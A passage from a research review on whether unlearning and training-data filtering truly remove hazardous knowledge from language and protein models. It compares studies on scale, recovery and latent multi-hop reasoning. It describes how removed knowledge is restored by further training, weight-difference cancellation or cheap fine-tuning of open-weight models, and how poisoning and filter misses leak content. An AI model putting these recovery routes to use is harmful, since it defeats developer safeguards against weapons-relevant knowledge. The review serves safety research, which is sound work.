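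This conflicts with the result from ordinary web pages, even though both studies used Zephyr and closely related unlearning methods. The choice of text may explain the conflict. Dang and colleagues took their unrelated articles from the same Wikipedia collection they had used during unlearning to preserve the model's other knowledge. The model already handled such text much as the original did, so further training on it would have changed the weights little. Doshi and Cooper Stickland's web pages came from a different collection, and training on them may have disrupted the suppression more. The studies also differed in how they scored answers and trained the model, and nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

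Whether text is "unrelated" to the removed topic may matter less than whether it differs from the text the developer used to preserve the model's other abilities during unlearning. In either case, the conflict is about what it takes to undo suppression. Recovery from unrelated text is even stronger evidence of suppression than recovery from related text, because unrelated text contains less that a model could use to rebuild the knowledge.

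When further training fails to restore knowledge, that is weaker evidence that the knowledge has gone. Dang and colleagues made another version of the model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with truthfulness. Training this version on biology text left its biology score at about 25% and lowered its general knowledge. But when the researchers used the original model to identify the change that unlearning had made and cancelled it, the biology score rose to 62.8%, so the knowledge was still there even though that round of training hadn't brought it back. Deleting weights can't add knowledge, yet deleting some from the version in the table raised its biology score to 57.2%.

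### When forgetting lasts

Damaging a model badly enough can make it forget permanently. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026, first released in 2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it destroys other knowledge. They gave a 6-billion-parameter model 100 successive requests to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. With moderate gradient ascent, accuracy on the removed material fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%.

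Further training on the removed material brought the score on that material back to 80.0% and the score on the retained material back to 65.0%. The first recovery isn't surprising, since the model was retrained on that text. The second is more informative, because the further training didn't include the retained material. Much of that knowledge must have survived too, although the two sets of text were similar enough that training on one probably raised the score on the other. More aggressive gradient ascent reduced both scores to zero, and they stayed close to zero after further training.

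Accuracy straight after unlearning hardly distinguished the model that later recovered the knowledge from the one that didn't, but their internal activations did. Xu and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations had moved along their two main directions of variation. The average distance was about 12 in the model that recovered and 133 in the other.

Developers want forgetting that is permanent but leaves other knowledge alone. Xu and colleagues found a case that came close, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the removed material fell to 27.8%, and further training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. The method also lowered accuracy on retained material by 14 points, most of which didn't come back. Xu and colleagues describe the forgetting as "seemingly irreversible", but they had restricted the further training to text outside the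 forget domain. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the removed text was enough to restore a model.

### More durable unlearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why unlearning is usually so easy to undo. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called minor components. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones. Many different texts share these, so further training on almost any similar text pushes them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that further training reverses in component $k$ is about

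$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary along that component, $t$ is the amount of further training and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 90% of the way, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 2%.

The remedy is to direct unlearning at the minor components. The researchers' method, MCU, leaves the dominant components out of the error that unlearning is meant to reduce, while an earlier technique, CIR, leaves them out of the weight updates. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cybersecurity questions from Deeb and Roger's test. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that makes some of the model's internal outputs on forget-domain text as different as possible from the originals.

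| Method | After unlearning | After further training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The best combination improves results substantially and barely affects general knowledge, although MMLU's average can hide losses in neighbouring subjects, as it did in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. Most of the gain comes from CIR, and MCU does little by itself. The gains were smaller when the researchers added either technique to RMU on biology questions. After further training, RMU alone ended at 49.8%, compared with 48.7% with MCU and 47.6% with CIR.

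*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces JensUn, a method that trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the removed facts while keeping its other answers the same. JensUn measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and has an upper limit. This makes the early changes gentle, so the model has less chance to lose other knowledge before training can restore it. For example, if the model initially gives "No" a 1% chance of being the first word, the push towards it is about forty times weaker than with the more usual measure.

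Singh and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every one of several rewordings of the question. By this strict standard, a 3-billion-parameter model retained none of the removed facts. Training models on other topics restored little of what was removed, and training them on part of the removed set restored little or none of the rest. They call the forgetting "almost irreversible". This is surprising because their method teaches a model to decline, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that refusal training is far easier to undo than ordinary unlearning. The experiments also covered only narrow facts and small models.

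Claims that unlearning lasts depend on how hard someone has tried to undo it. RepNoise, an earlier method, was designed to resist further training, but Deeb and Roger fully restored the knowledge by trying a wider range of training settings. Even perfect unlearning can't stop someone who has the model's weights from teaching it the same facts again.

### Larger models

There is less evidence on model size. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (June 2026) taught Qwen2.5 models of different sizes facts about invented authors, then used two methods to remove some of those facts. Before unlearning, the larger models had memorised more. In the fitted trends, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 86% higher at reproducing the exact answers and 29% higher when the questions are reworded, until the scores near their maximum. After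 unlearning, models of all sizes remembered similar amounts of the facts meant to be removed, and the larger ones kept more of everything else.

This is good news for developers, and it goes against the idea that knowledge necessarily gets harder to remove as models grow. But the comparison measured what the models could answer right after unlearning, when suppressed knowledge looks the same as removed knowledge. The models had also learned the facts by fine-tuning, which may have made the facts easier to remove.

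Xu and colleagues further trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and saw broadly the same pattern of collapse and recovery. They didn't measure whether larger models of the same design recover a greater share of what they lost. Even if larger models did, that wouldn't necessarily mean they are better at rebuilding knowledge, because they might have had more of it suppressed.

### What this means for the three positions

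The return of unlearned knowledge is much stronger evidence that unlearning suppressed the knowledge than that the model rebuilt it. Models have regained exact wording, arbitrary names and facts from a different field, none of which they could have worked out from the new text. This is strong evidence against most current unlearning methods, especially for open-weight models, but it does little to support the many-routes position. It supports the narrow-removal position to the extent that it favours filtering the training data, which leaves nothing to suppress.

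The return of unlearned knowledge doesn't show that models rarely rebuild missing facts by deduction. The clearest tests use facts that nobody could deduce, so that rebuilding can't affect the result. A hazardous capability may depend on facts that can be deduced from one another and from ordinary science. An unlearned model is a poor subject for testing whether such facts can be rebuilt, because anything it seems to work out may be something it never lost.

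## Does data filtering weaken or strengthen as models grow?

Unlike an unlearned model, a filtered model has no suppressed knowledge to recover. If it can answer questions about the removed topic, it must have worked out the answers, guessed them or learned them from text that the filter missed.

The many-routes position implies that a filter will achieve less as models grow, because a larger model should learn more from the related science the filter left in and from any hazardous documents it missed. The narrow-removal position implies that the filter will achieve more, because a larger model would also have learned more from the hazardous documents the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two unsolved questions: whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from text that a filter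 has passed as harmless.

These predictions could both be true. As models grow, a filtered model could fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size and still know more about the removed topic than a smaller filtered model does.

### Results at a single size

The 33% cut in harmful capabilities that Chen and colleagues reported at Anthropic comes from two scores on WMDP questions. The unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered model got 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the cut is

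$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

The 2.9-point drop looks large because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Each score also has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, filtering could have removed anywhere from about 25% to 41% of the above-chance score. Chen and colleagues describe the models only as medium-sized. Results from a model with this little knowledge of a topic can't establish how filtering would affect a much more knowledgeable one.

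In their comparison of filters, the classifier that best sorted the test documents needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so they tried it as a second step after one that needed less. The resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too different from real training text. A filter can therefore do very well in testing and still achieve nothing in training, which is one possible explanation for the weak results Jerry Wei described.

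O'Brien and colleagues had more knowledge to remove, because they trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Their strictest filter dropped about 8% of the documents in the main training set, and even with a classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, and badly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes left models easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

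O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, 6.9 billion parameters, and called for others to establish how the effect of data filtering changes with scale.

### Compute slowdown

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured the effect of filtering in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small know too little about weapons for a useful test, so the researchers filtered out medical content instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They compared document filters, which drop whole pages, with token filters, which drop only the unwanted words and phrases. For example, a token filter might remove a remark about food poisoning from a page about hydroponic farming and keep the rest.

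They expressed the results as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the forget domain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes. For each, record the training compute and the error on medical text, meaning how badly the model predicts the next token.
2. Draw a curve through these points, which shows the error falling as compute rises.
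3. Train a filtered model with some amount of compute, $C$, and measure its error on the same text.
4. Find the point on the curve with the same error, and read off the compute there, $C'$. The slowdown is $C / C'$.

With both kinds of filter, the slowdown increased with model size. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

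Error falls slowly as compute rises, so a slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model is moderately worse at medicine, not thousands of times worse. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the compute reduces error by 11%. A slowdown of 30 then means an error about 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 means one about 57% higher.

The exact figure is also uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the data. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model used roughly 870 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they list.

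Other tests provide strong evidence that the effect is large. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They scored slightly below the unfiltered model on biology and about the same on subjects further from medicine. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as "a type of bacteria".

### Does the gap itself grow?

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from the training data, and kept virology. They measured the effect with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to match the filtered model's final error. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a slowdown of 2. As the models grew, the ratio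 on the removed subjects fell, while performance on virology and general text held steady.

A smaller experiment with children's stories shows how much a model can learn about a topic without training on it. A model trained without any stories about deadlines still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them. Stories about deadlines are mostly ordinary English, which the model had learned from stories on other topics.

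Roland and colleagues think this also explains the trend. Much of what a small model learns from any subject is grammar and common vocabulary, and it can learn those from other text. A larger model has already learned them, so more of its further improvement comes from the subject itself, and a filter takes that away. They present this as speculation, and they trained each of their 2- and 5-billion-parameter models only once.

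However, the slowdown can grow even if the difference in error stays the same. The curve flattens as models improve, so making up the same difference takes more and more compute. On the illustrative curve above, an extra error of 0.4 corresponds to a slowdown of about 7 times when the unfiltered model's error is 4, and about 37 times when it is 2.

Something like this may be happening with document filters. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also removed medicine from models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. The table shows how much each filter raised a model's error on the correct answers to medical questions.

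| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The difference hardly changed with the document filter. It grew with the token filter, but part of the final increase may be due to the researchers filtering more heavily at the largest size, so it isn't clear that larger models always lose more from filtering. But if general knowledge were increasingly making up for the removed documents, the document-filtered models should have caught up with the unfiltered ones, and they didn't.

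### Filtering viruses out of protein models

The most detailed evidence on scale comes from models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. These models help researchers design medicines and enzymes, and developers usually release their weights openly.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. All the models had the same amount of training. But in the studies of medicine and cybersecurity, the larger models were also trained on more text, so those studies can't separate the effect of size from that of more training text.

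The researchers tested how well the models filled in hidden letters and predicted the effects of mutations. For the mutation test, they compared each model's ranking of mutations with a ranking from laboratory measurements. The score is a correlation, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The table shows what changed when they removed all viral proteins from the training data.

| Parameters | Added error on viral proteins | Change in viral mutation score |
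|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The error added by filtering grew with each increase in model size, so here the gap grew as well as the compute needed to close it. The changes in the mutation score are statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, filtering never changed the error by more than 0.008. In a third test, predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, the filtered models also fell further behind on viral proteins as they grew.

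Filtering reduced the gains from scale on viral proteins but barely changed them on non-viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231, so the filtered model gained 99% as much. The 36% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, but the whole interval is far below 99%.

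However, a growing average gap between filtered and unfiltered models is weak evidence about the particular knowledge a developer most wants to remove. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a single family of viruses accounts for more than three-quarters of the error added by filtering, and the unfiltered models performed best on that family. At the one model size for which the researchers give this breakdown, the added error on proteins from viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens was only about a fifth as large as on proteins from other viruses that infect humans.

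#### Wider filters

The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the training data. The widest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, about 4.8% of the data. For the model with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins raised the added error from 0.102 to 0.161, a steeply diminishing return. The widest filter did almost no harm to performance on non-viral proteins.

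The narrower filters mostly affected only the virus families they removed. This suggests that these models learn about a family mainly from that family's own proteins, which would make a narrow topic easier to remove by filtering.

For the two smallest models, removing the lookalike proteins as well as the viral ones made no further measurable difference. At 3 billion parameters, it added another 0.086 to the error, about a third of the total effect. The larger model had been learning something useful about viral proteins from similar proteins that weren't labelled as viral, and the smaller models hadn't. That is what the many-routes position would predict. However, some of the lookalikes may be mislabelled viral proteins, in which case the larger model was learning from viral data that the narrower filter had missed, not making inferences from related proteins. Either way, the larger model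 required a wider filter than the smaller ones.

#### Learning from permitted data

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) observes that even a complete filter may leave permitted data that supports the removed task. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by further training their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model.

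The 63% figure overstates how much of the removed knowledge came back, because the further training taught the model to predict the effects of mutations in general, which helps on any protein. The filtered model was still 0.091 behind an unfiltered model given the same training, which is the fairer comparison. The figures imply an original gap of about 0.116, so by that comparison only about a fifth of it had closed. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed only 33% of the gap to the original unfiltered model.

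Still, a user doesn't care whether a model improved through general skill or recovered knowledge. Permitted data considerably improved the filtered model's performance on a task its developer had tried to keep it from doing well.

### How ability can rise while the gap grows

Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models got better at predicting viral proteins as they grew, but the unfiltered models improved faster, so the gap widened. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern in medicine, where error fell more slowly with scale in filtered models than in unfiltered ones.

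Compute slowdown makes the point easy to calculate. If a filtered model has had compute $C$ and its slowdown is $S$, then on the removed topic it is as good as an unfiltered model with compute

$$E = \frac{C}{S}.$$

Suppose a developer uses a thousand times as much compute for its next model, and the slowdown grows from 30 to 300. The filter is then ten times as effective by this measure, but $E$ has still grown by a factor of 1,000 / 10, or 100, so the new filtered model is much better at the removed topic than the old one. Ability stops rising only if the slowdown grows at least as fast as compute.

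Which quantity matters depends on what the developer is worried about. If a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, a growing slowdown delays that point but may not prevent it. The gap is more relevant if the worry is how much the model adds to what people can already get from other models, because a filtered model far behind the available unfiltered ones adds little.

### What a filter misses

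All these comparisons also depend on the filter's mistakes. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English pages it was trained on. If a filter misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless pages, a model might learn from them in the same way.

The hazardous documents that a filter misses are likely to matter more as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example and have larger training sets. A filter that misses 1% of hazardous documents leaves ten times as many of them in a training set ten times the size. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour, has found that the number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. From this, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) infer in *Beyond Data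 Filtering* that larger models will need more accurate filters to get the same protection.

Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens to test how much a filter's accuracy matters, and found that even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, and a large enough model can still learn most of the harmless material from what remains. But heavy filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford warn that filters could eventually become more effective only up to some model size and less effective beyond it, if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

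Selective gradient masking, the method that Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement, is partly a response to this problem. It lets labelled hazardous text change only a small group of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled hazardous text can change any weight, but in practice it mostly changes the weights that already specialise in the topic, so the deletion also removes much of what the model learned from it.

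Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish from the models and measured how much remained. In one test, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the removal, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, about 0.7%. With a filter, the leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from anything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these is tiny.

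Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the wider filter did. However, the model needed about 5% more compute to learn everything else equally well.

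Roland and colleagues developed a related method that gives each hazardous subject its own removable module. When every document was labeled correctly, it worked about as well as filtering at every model size. When half the labels were missing, it did much better: its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A developer could leave the modules in place for approved users, such as a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of the same research, says the company hasn't used the method in any of its production models and may never do so. It also warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

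### What it costs to undo a filter

Anyone with an open-weight model can try to teach it the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text from the removed field and found that the models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated text, which often undoes unlearning, restored none of the missing knowledge.

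In absolute terms, this isn't much protection. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable text could reverse the filter's effect for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that getting the text may be the main obstacle. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions and the accompanying texts, which cover only fairly harmless material. Collecting dangerous material would presumably take rarer expertise. This argument is weaker for protein models, because most of the relevant data is public.

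Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of undoing data filtering in protein models by training their filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. In the slowest cases, matching the unfiltered model cost about $1 at 150 million parameters, about $14 at 650 million and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. They suggest this steep rise could make cost a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but a hundredfold increase from the cost at 3 billion parameters would still be less than $8,000.

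#### Are larger models harder to retrain?

In the protein experiments, larger models needed a larger share of their original training compute to catch up. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend when filtered models were trained to catch up on medicine.

The results conflict partly because the studies set the amount of original training differently. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so retraining as a share of original training would fall even if every model needed the same amount of retraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so a larger share in their results means more retraining.

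Glarou and Jaggi report the amount of text itself. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The last column is for their own method, DETER, which repeatedly pushes the model away from some of the removed documents while it trains on the filtered text.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and DETER |
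|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With the document filter alone, larger models needed slightly less text. As a share of original training, the amount fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%, which agrees with Rathi and Radford. So the difference between medicine and proteins is not only due to the units.

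Maiwald and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. Larger models learn faster, which makes a filter easier to undo, but they may also start further behind and so have more to learn. For proteins, the gap grew so much that it outweighed the faster learning. For medicine with a document filter, Glarou and Jaggi found that the gap barely changed, so the filter was easier to undo in larger models. If this explanation is right, tamper resistance will rise with size only where the gap grows quickly enough. The protein trend is itself uncertain for the largest model, because the estimates are so broad that it may have needed no more data than the 650-million-parameter model, only more computing for each protein.

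DETER changed the trend for medicine. At the largest model size, retraining took about 20 times as much text with DETER as with the document filter alone, with only a small loss of general ability. Retraining still took only 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the original training.

#### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of how much further training a data filter can withstand range from 0.1 million tokens for Glarou and Jaggi's document filter to 300 million for the filter by O'Brien and colleagues. On Wikipedia biology, Shilov and colleagues found that a filtered model needed 85 to 92 million tokens to regain the removed knowledge, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU.

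The main reason is probably that the researchers tested for different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could. That took 0.1 million tokens, about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from, so the model may mostly have learned how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested the model on specific facts, which take much more text to learn. A claim that a filter resists a certain number of tokens of training therefore means little unless we know what the model could do at the end.

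*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Boyi Wei (not either of the Weis mentioned earlier), Siegel and Henderson, has a similar problem. It describes tests of a 7-billion-parameter genome model whose developers had filtered viruses that infect humans out of its training data. A small amount of training on related viruses made the model better at predicting the removed ones. Even without this training, its internal activations held some information about the effects of mutations in viruses.

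These results show that permitted or closely related data can support a removed task. We can't tell from them how much the filter achieved, because there was no unfiltered version of the same model for comparison. Wei and colleagues add that the model's predictions were too weak to help an attacker much.

### How far the evidence reaches

The largest language model in the experiments that vary model size has 5 billion parameters. Qwen3.5, one of the open-weight models that Jin and colleagues edited, has 35 billion, and the leading companies train their models with vastly more compute than any of these experiments used. A trend that holds from 50 million to 5 billion parameters might well continue, but the possible reversal that Rathi and Radford describe would appear only in models capable enough to learn from very few examples.

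How these models work matters as much as their size. The many-routes position is strongest for a model that can reason at length, combining knowledge from several fields and checking its own conclusions. The filtered models in these experiments mostly predicted text or answered short questions, and the protein models can't reason in words at all. The results therefore provide substantial evidence about what a model absorbs from permitted data, but very little about what it could deduce from that data. None of the experiments gave a filtered model days to work on a problem, as people now do with AI agents.

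The choice of topic may also have made filtering look more or less effective than it would be for weapons. Medicine is a huge field with its own vocabulary, so a classifier can recognise it fairly easily. A hazardous topic within biology is narrower and shares more of its language with harmless research. But a small topic also leaves less text for a filter to miss, and filtering it out removes less other text. Most of the studies measured how well models predict text, which reflects hazardous capability even less directly than the WMDP questions do.

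Within these limits, the findings on scale favour the narrow-removal position. In three series of experiments, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew, and in the fourth a document filter remained about as effective. None of the four showed general knowledge closing the gap. The protein models give the many-routes position some support, because the largest learned from lookalike proteins that were no use to the smallest, and filtered models still got better at the removed task as they grew. A filter may therefore put models further behind their unfiltered counterparts as they grow, yet still fail to keep a future model below a fixed level of danger. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it.

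## Can models infer or look up what their training left out?

Filtering out documents that state a fact usually leaves others that hint at it. If a developer deleted every page that gives the height of the Eiffel Tower, many pages comparing the tower with taller and shorter buildings would remain. A model might infer the height from those comparisons during training. It might also work the height out later, while reasoning about a question, or read it in a document that a user supplies.

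### Hints scattered through the training data

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could recover a censored fact from such hints. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of short documents, none of which revealed the fact on its own.

In one task, the training documents gave only distances and directions between real cities and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". A distance from Sydney puts the place on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from another city narrows it to two points at most, and a third distance usually identifies it. All the real cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model couldn't find the answer just by noticing which was nearest. After training on about 5,000 documents per place, GPT-3.5 gave the right name, such as Paris, 56% of the time, with none of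 the documents in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | What the documents contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from real cities to a code-named place | Which city it was | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of code-named coins | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but answers leaned the right way |
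| Functions | Inputs and outputs of code-named functions | Each function's formula | Right for most simple formulas, worse on complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden values, each 0 or 1, were odd or even | The hidden values | 80% probability on the correct value, on average |

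The coin task shows that a model can pool a large amount of evidence. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on the 80% coin put more weight on 80% than models trained on the 70% coin did, and this difference alone correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

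GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. On three of them, it was no better at predicting the training documents, so its advantage there came from better inference. This is what we would expect if the many-routes position is right, although the two models may have differed in design and fine-tuning method as well as size.

Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Their tasks were also easier than recovering a filtered topic in at least two ways. First, the model trained on thousands of uniform documents about the hidden facts and little else, whereas hints in ordinary training data are scattered among vast amounts of irrelevant text, although the researchers point out that the greater variety of ordinary data might also help. Second, GPT-3.5 had already learned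 about Paris in training and only had to connect a code name to a city it could have described in detail, while a filtered model may lack the knowledge needed to connect the hints to the missing topic.

That objection applies less to the coins and formulas, since nobody had told the model that a particular coin lands heads 70% of the time. But the model still inferred only a single number or a short rule of a familiar kind. These results complicate the idea that arbitrary facts can't be deduced. Such a fact is safe from deduction only if little else in the training data depends on it. No engineering principle implies the Eiffel Tower's height, for example, but enough comparisons would determine it.

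A related test on a later model had mixed results. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl prefers words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of these behaviours. When GPT-4o then saw some typical replies, it could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to name Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so it mainly had trouble connecting the replies to a description it had learned earlier.

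### Combining facts learned separately

A model may know all the supporting facts and still be unable to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about invented people. A model might learn from one document that Russ is married to Hay and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then be asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models did well when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they knew both facts perfectly.

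Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model produces "Hay" as an answer about Russ in a different internal form from the one it needs to look up facts about Hay. Writing the name down avoids this problem, because the model then reads it as ordinary text. They tried training the two facts into different layers, in the order the model would need them, but this didn't help.

Models did better when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of them came from the original training. In the second case, a model learned an invented person's favourite programming language and had to say, for example, who created that language. It answered about 20% of such questions immediately. It could answer about 65% when asked about the language directly, so it combined the two facts a little under a third of the time.

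Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, offer evidence about why models fail to combine facts. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some people, the training text also included statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, but for the rest it gave only single facts. After practice with single-fact questions, the models correctly answered 97% of such questions about the second group, but only about 1% of questions that required combining two facts.

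The researchers tried nine kinds of additional training text. With the best kind, the models correctly answered 76% of unseen two-step questions about people in the first group, but none helped with the second group. The additional training also didn't carry over to three-step questions about anyone. In the basic version of the experiment, models with 774 million parameters did no better on two-step questions than models with 124 million.

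This matters for filtering because the documents most likely to combine the supporting facts for a hazardous topic are the ones about that topic. A good filter removes those documents, so the model has the facts but no practice at combining them, as with the second group. For models that answer immediately, this supports the narrow-removal position.

Much larger models are less limited. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them with questions that combine real facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Greenblatt chose combinations that a model was unlikely to have seen before and allowed no written reasoning.

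| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Progress was also uneven, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing worse than the older Opus 4. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning helped with some of its answers. Still, the improvement since GPT-4 is large, and it supports the many-routes claim that combining facts gets easier as models improve.

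The results don't necessarily contradict those of Karmim and colleagues. Chemical elements and Nobel prizewinners appear in many contexts, so models have had a lot of practice using facts about them. Obscure technical facts may be more like the invented people in the second group.

Leading models now usually write out their reasoning, which removes most of this obstacle. A developer who hosts the model may also be able to monitor that reasoning. But someone still has to know which facts to combine. A question about where Russ's spouse was born specifies exactly what to look up, while a question about a removed fact may not.

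### Does reasoning derive new facts or recall old ones?

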